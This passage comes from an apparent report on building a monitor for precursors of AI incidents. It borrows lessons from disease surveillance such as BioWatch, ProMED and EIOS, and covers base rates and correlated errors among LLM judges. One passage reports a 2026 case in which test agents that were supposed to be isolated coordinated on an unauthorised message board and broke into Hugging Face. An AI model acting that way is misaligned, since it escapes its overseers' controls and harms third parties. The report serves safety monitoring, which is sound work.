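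An analyst can check any single flag by opening the source it cites, but Kucharski argues that someone tracking many rare events would spend so long on these checks that the software would save little time. One of his readers suggested a precedent from HIV testing in the 1980s, when laboratories screened blood with ELISA, a test that missed few infections, and then ran a Western blot on the positives to identify the false ones. The reader wondered what the equivalent second test for language models would be.

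### Adding two more checks

Suppose the example monitor passes every flagged cluster through a second check and then a third, each with the same 90% sensitivity and 1% false positive rate, and keeps only the clusters that all three flag. If the checks make their errors independently, the numbers for a year are:

| | Real precursors | Harmless clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 10 | 3,649,990 |
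| After the first check | 9 | 36,500 |
| After the second check | 8.1 | 365 |
| After the third check | 7.3 | 3.65 |

The PPV is now 7.3 / 10.95, or about 67%. In the odds form, the three likelihood ratios multiply to 90 × 90 × 90 = 729,000, which turns odds of 1 to 365,000 into odds of 2 to 1. But overall sensitivity has fallen to 73%, because each check misses a tenth of the real precursors that reach it.

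Now suppose that half of the 365 harmless clusters that pass the second check always pass the third as well. That is about 183 false alerts, and 1% of the other half adds about 2 more. The monitor ends the year with about 184 false alerts and 7.3 true ones, for a PPV of about 4%. Shared mistakes at this one step undo most of the gain from the third check.

The PPV also depends on how many real precursors there are:

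| Real precursors a year | PPV, one check | PPV, three independent checks | PPV, three checks with the shared mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.025% | 67% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.25% | 95% | 28% |

Being wrong about independence costs roughly as much here as overestimating the number of precursors tenfold or more.

### Why checks share their mistakes

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each one describes how a check performs on items that passed the earlier checks. Those items are unusual. For example, a harmless cluster that passed the first check might be a realistic news story about a training exercise in which an AI agent "shut down" a city's water pumps. A second copy of the same model will probably misclassify the story too, because it has the same training and reads the same text.

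In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), language models labelled posts that broke a platform's rules. When specialists reviewed the false positives, they typically found borderline material and rarely anything plainly innocent. Many of the monitor's 36,500 false flags may therefore be worth a glance. But the errors are then concentrated in the hard cases, which the next check is most likely to get wrong too.

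Switching to a model from another company helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when different companies had built them, so newer models may well share more errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of three models from three companies and found an average correlation of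 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such correlation does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and r = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The items on which all nine agreed matter most for the example monitor, because it raises an alert only when every check is positive.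 The panel was right on 90.9% of those items, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality.

If two checks in the example monitor each wrongly flag 1% of harmless clusters and their errors have a correlation of r, the chance that the second check repeats a mistake of the first is 0.01 + r × 0.99. With Kohli's correlation of 0.391, that chance is about 40%, so about 14,500 false flags would survive the second check, compared with 365 if the errors were independent. This estimate is rough because Kohli's models were wrong on about a third of the questions, and errors that happen 1% of the time may be more or less correlated. But it suggests that the invented case above, in which the second check was fully independent and the third failed on half of its items, was not especially pessimistic.

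News outlets have the same problem. Suppose a local paper believes a doctored screenshot and reports that an AI agent switched off pumps, and ten websites copy the story without checking it. They would have published it whether or not the pumps had stopped, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and barely changes the odds. A designer who treats a high number of outlets in a cluster as confirmation is counting the local paper's report eleven times.

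A useful second check therefore uses information that was unavailable to the first, such as a phone call to the utility, its pressure readings, or a reporter's account from the site. Missile warning crews compare satellite data with radar data for the same reason.

### The BioWatch record

BioWatch is a US government programme that samples the air of large cities for germs that terrorists might release. It is a good test of this arithmetic because its false positive rate is very low and the kind of attack it is meant to detect may never have happened. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched it in 2003. About 600 collectors in more than 30 urban areas draw air through filters, which technicians take to public health laboratories, normally once a day. The laboratories look for the DNA of a short list of dangerous microbes using PCR, which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there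 is enough to detect. They first run one PCR test per microbe. If it is positive, they run several more for other stretches of that microbe's DNA, and if those agree, they declare a "BioWatch Actionable Result".

In *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 149 declared BioWatch results from 2003 to 2014. None came from an attack or a threat to public health. By the rule of three, the chance that a declared result would come from a real attack was probably below 2%.

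A low false positive rate did not prevent this. In 2012 the chief medical officer of DHS, Alexander Garza, counted 37 detections in 7 million tests, or about 5 per million, according to CIDRAP News' *Public health officials respond to critique of BioWatch* (2012). GAO's yearly figures give at least 144 declared results by then, or about 20 per million. The gap may arise partly because GAO follows the programme's definition, which counts each collector separately, and one patch of bacteria can drift past several. Both rates are far below the example monitor's 1%. Yet even if terrorists attacked once a decade and BioWatch never missed an attack, GAO's figures imply about 124 false results for each true one, a PPV of under 1%.

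The two rounds of testing were supposed to prevent such errors, but the same bacterium could cause a false positive in both. Most of the 149 results came from tests for *Francisella tularensis*, which causes tularemia, and scientists attributed them to a harmless relative that lives in the environment. Until late 2011 the laboratories used tests from the same source, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), for both screening and verification. The relative shared enough DNA with the dangerous species to test positive in both. Nobody had measured how common the relative was because, experts told GAO, scientists had no reason to look before BioWatch.

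CDC officials and other experts called the results false positives, but DHS disputed the term. Garza wrote that finding a microbe that occurs naturally doesn't count as a false positive, and compared BioWatch to a smoke detector, which goes off for burnt toast as well as for a house fire. This argument is somewhat reasonable if the target is the microbe and experts decide afterwards whether there has been an attack. It fails for most of the 149, because in those cases the test detected a harmless relative of the microbe it was meant to find.

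The local officials who received these results were divided. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can't be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015) reports that false alarms threatened to disrupt the 2004 Super Bowl and the 2008 Democratic convention, and that health authorities disregarded the result each time, sometimes after hours of debate. David Persse, Houston's public health authority, told CIDRAP News that his experience had been "mostly positive". If BioWatch detected an anthrax release, he expected the city to have about three days' warning before patients reached hospital. He was more worried about a planned automated version. The existing tests gave him a number that he could weigh against what was happening in the city, but the new machines would report only positive or negative. Strong and marginal readings have different likelihood ratios in Bayes'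 rule, and a machine that reports only "positive" would not distinguish them.

False alarms fell after DHS changed its tests. In August 2011 it adopted a stricter cut-off for calling a test positive. It then replaced the screening tests with ones from the Department of Defense that look for different stretches of DNA, and in December 2012 it added tests designed to tell the dangerous species from its relatives. The yearly count fell from 23 in 2010 to 14 in 2011, 5 in 2012, and zero in both 2013 and 2014. GAO thought the drop was consistent with the changes having worked but did not test whether they caused it, and the count had swung widely before, from 19 in 2004 to 4 in 2005. A stricter cut-off also generally lowers sensitivity. GAO found that DHS lacked reliable information on which attacks the system could detect, so no one can say how much sensitivity was lost as false alarms fell.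 DHS rejected parts of that assessment but accepted the recommendations.

Attempts to replace BioWatch ran into the same difficulty. A prototype of the automated version produced several false readings in the New York subway in 2007 and 2008 (Los Angeles Times, *The biodefender that cries wolf*, 2012), and DHS cancelled it in 2014. The next replacement, begun in 2019, was to use sensors that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can also set off. Programme officials hoped to filter out those false alarms with an algorithm that detects unusual patterns, although nobody had used one for this purpose in a civilian city (GAO, *DHS Exploring New Methods to Replace BioWatch*, 2021). DHS later paused the project (Defense Daily, *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*). In April 2026 it was still offering cities money to run the original system, with the same 24-hour filters and PCR tests (*BioWatch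 Limited Competition 2026*).

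## Choosing sources: what disease surveillance gained and paid

The example monitor sorts 10,000 clusters a day because its designers chose to feed it that many. They could add sources that might catch a precursor reported only in a local newspaper, or drop sources that mostly create extra work. Disease surveillance teams have faced this choice since the 1990s, and a few have measured the benefits and drawbacks of reading more.

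### Fifty-six sources or a thousand

The WHO-led platform EIOS collects articles from around 15,000 public sources and sorts them into more than 600 categories, according to *Epidemic intelligence data of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, European Region, 2012 to 2022*. More than 110 countries use it, and WHO added more AI in version 2.0 (*Public health round-up* describes the launch). No team can read everything on the platform, so each team selects what to read.

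A team at the Robert Koch Institute (RKI), Germany's national public health institute, looks for outbreaks abroad that could affect Germany. When the team made EIOS its main media-monitoring tool in January 2023, it selected 56 sources that its officers had previously checked by hand. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of that selection over ten working days in July 2023. Each morning the officer on duty read the new articles from the 56 sources, as usual, and checked several restricted channels, such as the system EU governments use to warn each other of outbreaks. In parallel, an evaluator screened a second set of more than 1,000 sources, which EIOS labels as medical, official, scientific or non-governmental.

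Over the two weeks the team reported 20 signals. (RKI uses "signal" even for items that its officers have verified.) The two sets of sources compared as follows:

| | 56 chosen sources | More than 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in two weeks | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Articles per working day | 114 | 3,555 |
| Signals caught by the day of screening, out of 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Signals per 1,000 articles | 13.2 | 0.5 |

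The larger set of sources yielded one more signal but added 34,408 articles. At ten seconds an article, the officer's daily reading would have grown from 19 minutes to nearly ten hours. Signals also appeared a median of half a day earlier in the larger set. But the team typically took two days to report a signal after it appeared, or one day excluding weekends and other days off, so adding a weekend shift might have saved as much time as adding a thousand sources.

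The test was somewhat lenient on the short list because the 20 signals were ones the team itself had reported, so an outbreak that the team overlooked could not count as a miss for either set. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues accept that sensitivity might have been lower against a different reference set, and their paper includes data that could help form one. Between February and August 2023, a weekly teleconference of German health authorities discussed 36 international signals, nine of which had not come from the RKI team. That suggests the team supplied about 75% of what the authorities wanted to discuss, although the teleconference had its own selection criteria. The sample of 20 signals is also small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two sensitivities, 53–88% and 58–92%, overlap almost completely.

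Four of the 20 signals were in neither set on the day. They came through restricted official channels: two from the EU warning system, one from a daily report by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, and one by email. Three of the four appeared in the larger set later, so for those three the official channels gave the team earlier warning than public news could have.

The evaluation also found a fault unrelated to the number of sources the team chose. By December 2023, 21 of the 56 sources were supplying no articles. EIOS marked five as inactive but still listed the other 16 as working, and nobody had been checking. An analyst who sees no articles from a source can't tell whether the feed has failed or the week is quiet. A monitor therefore needs an automatic check on how much each source delivers, particularly if its designers plan to use quiet weeks to put an upper bound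 on the base rate.

### What happens when systems are pooled

A designer can combine several complete systems, instead of adding individual sources, and accept a flag from any of them. Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues (2013) tried this with H5N1 bird flu in *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems Integrated in the Early Alerting and Reporting*. They chose H5N1 because countries must report cases to WHO or the World Organisation for Animal Health, which gave the researchers an official list to compare against. That list had 29 events for March 2010, 14 in people and 15 in animals. The researchers counted how many each system had picked up that month before the official notice appeared. The systems included HealthMap, ProMED and four others run from the United States, Japan, the EU and Finland.

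| System | Signals | Events detected early, out of 29 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argus | 103 | 9 (31%) | 9% |
| BioCaster | 95 | 11 (38%) | 12% |
| HealthMap | 126 | 11 (38%) | 9% |
| MedISys | 347 | 11 (38%) | 3% |
| ProMED | 37 | 9 (31%) | 24% |
| Puls | 80 | 11 (38%) | 14% |
| All six pooled | 788 | 21 (72%) | 3% |

Barboza and colleagues warn against ranking the systems by these figures, because the systems were built for different purposes. The most important result is in the bottom row, where pooling roughly doubled the share of events detected early and left users with about 37 signals to read for each event.

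The two numbers move in opposite directions because correct detections overlap, while mistakes mostly accumulate. The six systems made 62 correct early detections of only 21 different events, so 41 were duplicates. The pooled system also included all 726 signals that the researchers had already marked as wrong.

The same thing would happen to the example monitor if its designers added a second detector with the same 90% sensitivity and 1% false positive rate and accepted a flag from either. If the detectors' errors were independent, sensitivity would rise from 90% to 99%, but the false positive rate would rise from 1% to 1.99% and the PPV would fall by almost half. Requiring several checks to agree lowers both sensitivity and the false positive rate, and raises the PPV.

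The H5N1 study counted a signal as wrong if it duplicated an earlier one or arrived on or after the day of the official notice, so many of the "wrong" signals were true but useless. Software that merges duplicates would improve on the 3%. The six systems together caught 72% of events, but they would have caught 1 − (0.69² × 0.62⁴), or 93%, if they had missed events independently.

The researchers also searched the systems' full archives, without limiting the search to March, and added a seventh system, Canada's GPHIN. Each system alone found between 38% and 72% of the events before the official notice, and the seven together found 93%, on average 10.2 days ahead. Six of the 29 events appeared in only one system. A rule that required two systems to agree would have missed those six and caught 21.

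But agreement between systems is weaker evidence when they take signals from one another. *Factors Influencing Performance of Internet-Based Biosurveillance Systems Used in Epidemic Intelligence*, a later study by Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues (2014), traced where six systems had obtained their signals on 86 outbreaks. The systems got 23% of the signals from one another. The three mainly automated systems took between 39% and 49% of their signals this way, while the three with human analysts took about 1%. HealthMap caught 85% of the outbreaks before the French public health institute published them, but only 50% if the signals it took from other systems are left out. The systems with human analysts caught about 70% either way.

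Of the 86 outbreaks, 84 (98%) were detected early by at least one of the six systems. Like RKI's figures, that rate overstates the systems' performance, because the list of outbreaks came from the French institute's own bulletin, and its staff used such systems to find outbreaks.

### How much earlier than the authorities

From June to October 2023, eight trained staff at South Korea's Disease Control and Prevention Agency screened 99,945 items on EIOS. They kept 2,844 as signals and, after verification, classed 425 as events that might threaten the country. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea*, compared these events with those WHO posted in the same months. The agency had found eight of WHO's events an average of 20 days before WHO posted them. It learned of seven others from WHO, and its staff had not classed another five as events.

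That is one early find for every 12,500 articles and 355 signals. Whether the effort was worthwhile depends on the eight finds, which included an outbreak of the deadly Nipah virus in India (16 days ahead) and one of diphtheria in Guinea (38 days). Not all 425 were discoveries, since they included updates on outbreaks the agency already knew about, and 111 were dengue. The 20-day lead time is also generous, because it runs to the date WHO posted the event, and WHO may have known about it some time earlier.

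Medialdea Carrera, El Sabri and colleagues (*Building the future of public health intelligence*, 2025) report that EIOS was the first to detect nearly half of the public health events in WHO's African Region between 2018 and 2023, before official notification. Most of them work at the WHO centre that hosts EIOS, but the figure is in line with the H5N1 and Korean results.

All of these results came from people reading individual reports. Counting reports works much worse. In *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*, Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge (2022) used a statistical method to find weeks when the number of influenza reports on HealthMap and EIOS jumped in each of 24 countries, and compared the jumps with laboratory-confirmed cases. The method detected 175 of 238 outbreaks, but only 22 (9% of the 238) within two weeks of their start. In 15 of the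 countries, the jump on EIOS typically came when the outbreak was more than half over.

Influenza is a hard test because, as Ganser and colleagues point out, newspapers do not treat the arrival of flu season as news. An AI agent shutting down a water utility would get more attention. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about systems that raise a flag when the number of stories about AI failures suddenly rises. Journalists write most of their stories once an event is well known, so the count is highest when a warning is least useful. The early detections of H5N1 came instead from the first report of each event.

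HealthMap's coverage was also uneven. It had few reports from 12 of the 24 countries and did not search for news in those countries' official languages. Ganser and colleagues expected language to explain much of the difference in performance, but they did not find it to be a factor. They did find that the number of reports mattered, at least for how early the systems detected an outbreak. With only 24 countries, the analysis could not separate such causes well. An AI monitor that reads mainly English would probably have the same blind spots, and it would receive reports of precursors in thinly covered countries late or not at all.

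### ProMED and the cost of human judgement

ProMED relies on people to select what it reports. Its editors go through emails, news and official websites and pass the items worth pursuing to specialist moderators. According to *SARS-ANI*, which draws on ProMED's reports for a dataset of animal infections, the moderators assess whether the information is accurate, interpret it, and add comments and references to earlier reports. In 2010 the process was still entirely manual and produced about seven reports a day (*Landscape of international event-based biosurveillance*). In the H5N1 comparison, ProMED sent the fewest signals of the six systems and had the highest PPV, while detecting nearly as many events as the others.

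Expert moderation does not settle whether a report matters. Rolland, Lazarus and colleagues (2020), in *Early Detection of Public Health Emergencies of International Concern*, followed up 371 events that ProMED had posted between 2007 and 2018 as undiagnosed disease in people. Of these, 127 (34%) eventually received a diagnosis. Only 24 (6.5%) also appeared in WHO's outbreak news, a median of 18.5 days after ProMED's first post. Those 24 included Ebola, Zika and a case of contaminated milk powder in China. The other 244 events were never diagnosed, so nobody can count them as hits or false alarms. Operators of an AI monitor should likewise expect some cases in which nobody ever establishes what the AI system did.

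ProMED also publishes reports that are still uncertain. On 4 October 2026 it posted a report whose heading described a fatal case of pneumonic plague in a laboratory worker in Irkutsk, Russia. The next day, a post in Russian described a fatal case of ordinary pneumonia in the same region and included a denial that it was plague. Subscribers have to be able to interpret conflicting reports like these, and most are professionals who can.

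This model depends on paying experts, and the expense nearly ended it. ProMED's parent, the International Society for Infectious Diseases (ISID), launched an appeal for $1 million in October 2022 and raised $20,000, according to ISID's *Important Updates to ProMED* (2023). Its traditional funders had switched to funding individual projects, assuming that governments would cover the running costs. Other organisations were also reusing ProMED's reports without paying. ISID switched off ProMED's Twitter and RSS feeds to stop them, limited archive searches to the previous month, and announced paid subscriptions.

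In August 2023, 21 of ProMED's 38 paid editors and moderators went on strike and asked for a new home for the service, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Long-running ProMED email service for alerting world to disease outbreaks* (2023), which reproduces part of a *Science* article. ISID acknowledged in its *Statement on the Future of ProMED* that it had delayed some moderators' payments. Speed had also become a problem. A *WIRED* article reposted by the same center describes how breaking-news accounts on Twitter, often citing no source, would publish a story before ProMED had finished checking it.

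ProMED survived and relaunched in April 2025 with paid subscriptions. A free account now gives access to five full posts a month, a limit ProMED announced with its new website. ProMED's *31 Years Strong and Still Growing* acknowledges that many users were upset and says the aim is to stop relying entirely on donors. ProMED has 30 expert moderators in 24 countries, and ISID's *Invest in the Mission* reports 14,962 users, compared with about 20,000 subscribers in 2023.

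According to the same page, output is more than 8,400 reports a year, or 23 a day, up from eight to ten a day in 2023. Not all of these are outbreak reports. Of the 21 posts dated 5 October 2026 on ProMED's *Protecting Global Health, One Alert at a Time*, eight summarised research, mostly on antibiotic resistance.

*Reviewing a Harrowing Year for Outbreaks That Included Ebola, Avian Influenza, Measles* (Davis, 2026) describes BEACON, a newer system at Boston University that combines human monitors with AI tools. This combination should cost less per report, but nobody has yet published a comparison with ProMED like the one in the H5N1 study.

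ISID's decision to turn off its feeds affected more than its own readers, because automated systems had been taking up to half their signals from other systems. A moderated service that closes or charges for access can therefore lower the sensitivity of several monitors that seem independent of it. Anyone designing an AI monitor that draws on the AI Incident Database, or on any other archive with a small staff, should find out who funds the archive.

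### What a monitor of AI incidents could read

RKI's result supports starting with a short list of news sources. Suppose the example monitor's designers found a set of sources that carried only 400 of the 10,000 daily clusters but eight of the ten yearly precursors. With the same software, the monitor would flag 7.2 real precursors and about 1,460 harmless clusters a year. The PPV would rise from 0.025% to about 0.5%, and the analyst would read four flags a day instead of 100, but sensitivity would fall from 90% to 72%.

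It is hard to know which sources belong on the list. RKI's officers had experience with theirs, but nobody has comparable experience with sources for AI precursors. A designer could instead copy RKI's evaluation by reading a broad set of sources alongside the short list for a few weeks and adding any that was first to report something important. RKI identified seven sources to add this way. With only ten precursors a year, the designer would have to judge sources by their reporting of smaller incidents and hope that the same outlets also report precursors.

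Official reports of AI incidents correspond to the restricted channels that gave RKI four of its 20 signals. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours, according to The Payper's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In disease surveillance, open sources beat official notices by 10 to 20 days on average. If outsiders can see the harm, a news monitor will often beat a 15-day deadline, but it will have much less time to beat a 72-hour one.

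These reports go to state officials, however. SB 53, as passed in 2025, exempts them from California's public records law and provides only for a yearly summary with the details removed. RKI receives restricted warnings because it is a government institute, but a university or charity running an AI monitor would have to negotiate access or accept learning of some incidents only when the press does.

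Insiders could fill part of that gap. SB 53 protects employees who report serious risks, and ProMED, which accepts first-hand accounts anonymously, offers a model for receiving their reports. Insiders would probably supply few reports, since experts supplied only 8% of the undiagnosed events that Rolland and colleagues studied and the press supplied nearly all the rest. But an engineer's account of an incident inside a company may contain information that no journalist has, so such accounts would be valuable even if they arrived only once a year.

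Security notices, in which companies and government agencies describe break-ins and software flaws, are easier to process than news because they follow a regular format. They usually describe what an intruder did to a computer, but it is often not yet known whether the intruder was a person, a person using an AI model or an AI agent acting alone. Whether the event counts as a precursor depends on that distinction. Security notices are probably more useful for checking signals from other sources than for finding new ones.

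Companies' own logs come closest to recording events directly, as a seismometer does, but relying on them leaves the base-rate problem to the company. Someone there has to find the few episodes that matter among a reported tens of thousands, and outsiders depend on that person's judgement and willingness to share the result.

An incident in July 2026 shows how much the choice of source can matter. AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its findings the following month in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined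 the attack.

The agents' messages were probably the earliest sign, and OpenAI was best placed to see them. Hugging Face could have noticed the intrusion, though it might not have known that AI agents were behind it. Everyone else had to wait until one of the two companies, or someone who worked there, disclosed it. Until then, a monitor with 15,000 news sources would have had no more evidence than one with 56. The law would not have guaranteed an earlier warning either, because New York's 72-hour rule was not yet in force and a break-in that injured nobody might not have met California's definition. A designer who wanted to learn of such an event sooner would need an agreement with the companies that could see it, including likely victims such as Hugging Face, which have less reason than the developer to keep quiet.

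## Sorting reports with language models and analysts

A monitor's sources deliver far more text than its staff can read, so software has to cut it down. The usual steps are to remove duplicates, group articles about the same event, translate those in foreign languages, score each event for relevance and severity, rank the results and pass the top of the list to a person. The order varies. For example, *EpiGator* (2026), an outbreak monitor that uses language models, filters by keyword and classifies for relevance before it groups articles into events. Whatever the order, later steps cannot recover a report that an earlier step wrongly discards.

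### How GPHIN divides the work

The Canadian network GPHIN divides the sorting between older software and analysts. According to the review panel's report for the Public Health Agency of Canada, about 7,000 articles enter the system each day. The software flags near-identical copies, assigns topics, translates foreign articles and scores each article for relevance. The scoring allows for figurative language, so that "Bieber Fever" spreading along a singer's tour route is not mistaken for an outbreak. The software then deletes low-scoring articles, publishes high-scoring ones directly in GPHIN's database and sends the rest to analysts.

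That leaves people about 3,500 articles a day to read, of which they publish 1,000 to 1,500. GPHIN had the equivalent of 11 to 13 full-time staff between 2015 and 2021. Twelve people working 37.5 hours a week could spend about 66 seconds per article on the week's 24,500 articles, but compiling a daily report takes up much of that time, so most articles can't get more than a glance.

When an analyst sees something worrying, the team on shift discusses it with the senior epidemiologist. They ask whether the event is unusual, whether its effects are serious, whether it could spread internationally and whether the source is credible. If a director agrees, GPHIN emails nearly 1,000 subscribers. GPHIN calls this email an alert, but the panel pointed out that it is a signal under WHO's definitions, because the analysts have only partly verified it.

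GPHIN's software removes half of the articles, so GPHIN can rely on its analysts to catch the software's scoring errors, except in articles scored low enough to be deleted. The example monitor's software removes 99% of its clusters before the analyst sees them, so the quality of that software matters much more.

### Removing duplicates and grouping events

*The Medicine Quality Monitoring Globe* (Freifeld, Van Assche and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the news in five languages for fake and substandard medicines. Its software treats two reports as duplicates if 90% of the text in their headlines matches. Among 1,165 reports that analysts had sorted by hand, it removed only 249 of the 817 duplicates (30%) and wrongly removed 10 of the 348 originals (3%).

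Wrongly merging reports of two different events is worse than missing a duplicate, because the duplicate takes a minute to read, while a wrong merge can hide an event completely. For this reason, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which used a language model to combine three databases of AI incidents, instructed the model to keep records apart when unsure.

Wrong merges are most likely where they do the most harm. Suppose an AI agent switches off the pumps at one water utility, and a week later an agent built on the same model does so at another. The two stories will read almost alike. If the software merges them, the example monitor misses the pattern its third tier is meant to find. The monitor has to record that the two reports share a cause without treating them as one event. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) offers a possible starting point, treating the task of linking a new report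 to related entries in the AI Incident Database as a search problem.

To find a shared cause, the software also has to identify the AI system involved. The medicine monitor has a similar task, and its dictionary of drug names found 51% of the correct products in English reports. If the example monitor did no better at identifying AI models, it would correctly tag all three incidents in a pattern only about 13% of the time. Language models should do better than a dictionary, but a designer would need to measure how much better.

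The OECD monitor compares each new event's summary with existing ones, picks the ten most similar, and uses a language model to judge whether any of them belong together. The monitor writes the summary and severity rating when it first adds an event, then keeps adding new articles for up to four days. An outage that affected 200 people on the first day and 20,000 on the third could therefore keep its original rating. A warning system should reassess an event's severity whenever it adds new reports.

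### Classifiers before language models

HealthMap was an early attempt to have software do most of the sorting. *HealthMap global infectious disease monitoring through automated classification and visualization*, published in 2008, tested the system's classifier on 778 reports covering 87 disease categories and 89 countries. The classifier was right 84% of the time overall, 91% for ProMED messages, which follow a regular structure, and 81% for Google News stories. These figures do not separate misses from false flags.

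*Surveillance for Neisseria meningitidis Disease Activity and Transmission Using Information Technology* (Ahmed, Oviedo-Orta et al., 2015) describes a later version of the software, which checked each report against dictionaries of about 250 diseases and 25,000 places. It assigned the report to one of five categories by comparing its words and short phrases with those in tens of thousands of earlier documents. Reports in "Breaking News" and "Warning" went straight onto a public map, while "Old News", "Context" and "Not Disease Related" stayed hidden. Analysts corrected mistakes afterwards, and the software learned from the corrections.

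An AI monitor needs similar categories because much AI news is commentary. Annotators for *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents in the news, labelled 2,000 AI-related reports and found that 70% had nothing to do with risk. They used a separate label for articles that discussed AI risks without describing a particular incident.

The medicine monitor uses a classifier much like HealthMap's, adapted from a method for catching spam email. Its developers set it to catch about 90% of relevant reports, judging a miss to be worse than a false flag. Computer scientists usually call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision". The results on two samples were:

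| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Relevant reports | 616 | 68 |
| Relevant reports flagged | 552 | 65 |
| Harmless reports flagged | 955 | 160 |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 90% | 96% |
| False positive rate | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| PPV (precision) | 37% | 29% |

The French classifier had lower error rates of both kinds but also a lower PPV, because relevant reports were nine times rarer in French. Its likelihood ratio was about 89, close to the 90 assumed for the example monitor, so that assumption is realistic even for fairly old technology.

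It is less clear how much a language model adds at this stage. In *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), simple classifiers trained on labelled articles agreed with a human coder about which news was relevant slightly more often than generative language models did, though all of them scored a kappa of 0.8 or more. In *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach*, a keyword filter and a language model classified Canadian tweets about COVID-19 measures with similar sensitivity and specificity for every topic except vaccination, where the language model's sensitivity was higher, at 0.88.

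Trained classifiers need plenty of examples, though. There are thousands of stories about AI failures but only about ten precursors a year. A designer could therefore use a classifier that takes little compute to find the stories about AI failures, then have a language model check those stories against a written definition of a precursor.

Keyword filters can miss AI incidents whose first reports don't mention AI, as might happen when a utility's pumps stop. The filter in *RiskNet* recovered 9,138 of 9,561 articles from two incident databases, a sensitivity of 95.6%, but people had already connected those articles with AI. The OECD monitor would miss the pump report too, because it takes in only events that already carry an AI-related tag. To catch such cases, the example monitor would also have to let through unexplained failures of critical infrastructure, which would produce extra flags.

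### Language-model pipelines in use

The OECD's news feed covers more than 150,000 articles a day. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and the larger GPT-4o, first sort the AI-related events using only a summary of each. They then do the same with the full text of the individual articles, and the event takes the articles' most common label. If no article qualifies, the event is dropped.

Checking the full text can add information missing from the summary, but the majority vote suits a statistical record more than a warning system. If one local reporter has established that patients died and five other outlets write only that patients could have died, the vote classifies the event as a hazard. No step in the OECD's description involves a person.

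MIT's AI Incident Tracker processes reports that the AI Incident Database has already accepted. Mylius's first version of the tool called a language model twice for each incident, first to summarise the reports and classify the harm, then to rate its severity. The second call received only a structured list of harms, because commentary in the original articles had contributed to wrong ratings. The tool also stored a short justification for every decision so that people could trace errors.

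In June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative also gave eight models the ten incidents that its two reviewers had rated. The reviewers had agreed at a weighted kappa of 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. They then settled their differences, and the researchers compared each model's ratings with the agreed labels. On severity, type of risk and cause, several models matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement with each other. The reviewers' agreement on severity was low, so it was easy to match. The agreed labels also contain fewer mistakes than one person's first attempt, so a model can agree with them more closely than the reviewers agreed with each other without being better than either reviewer.

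The models had more trouble with the EU risk levels, and four of the eight agreed with the reviewers less than chance would predict. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on every classification. But the researchers tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents they came from, so the improvement may not carry over to new incidents. They plan to check future versions against a separate set.

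Sentinel uses models to filter the news but relies mainly on its human forecasters. In *Sentinel*, rai and NunoSempere (2025) explain that a cheap model can do the initial reading, leaving only the refinement to expensive ones. They estimated that even shallow parsing of Reddit would cost about 50 cents a forum, or $50,000 for the 100,000 forums they wanted to cover. In November 2025 the team was spending around $500 a month on models and about $85,000 a year on five part-time forecasters, so the forecasters cost roughly 14 times as much as the models.

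Sentinel reports a Brier score of 0.1777 for its forecasts. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. rai and NunoSempere admit that it is unclear what to compare their score with, because it depends on how hard the questions were. The score is nearly useless for very rare events, because a forecaster who gave every cluster in the example monitor a probability of zero would score 0.000003 and miss every precursor.

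### How well the models judge incidents

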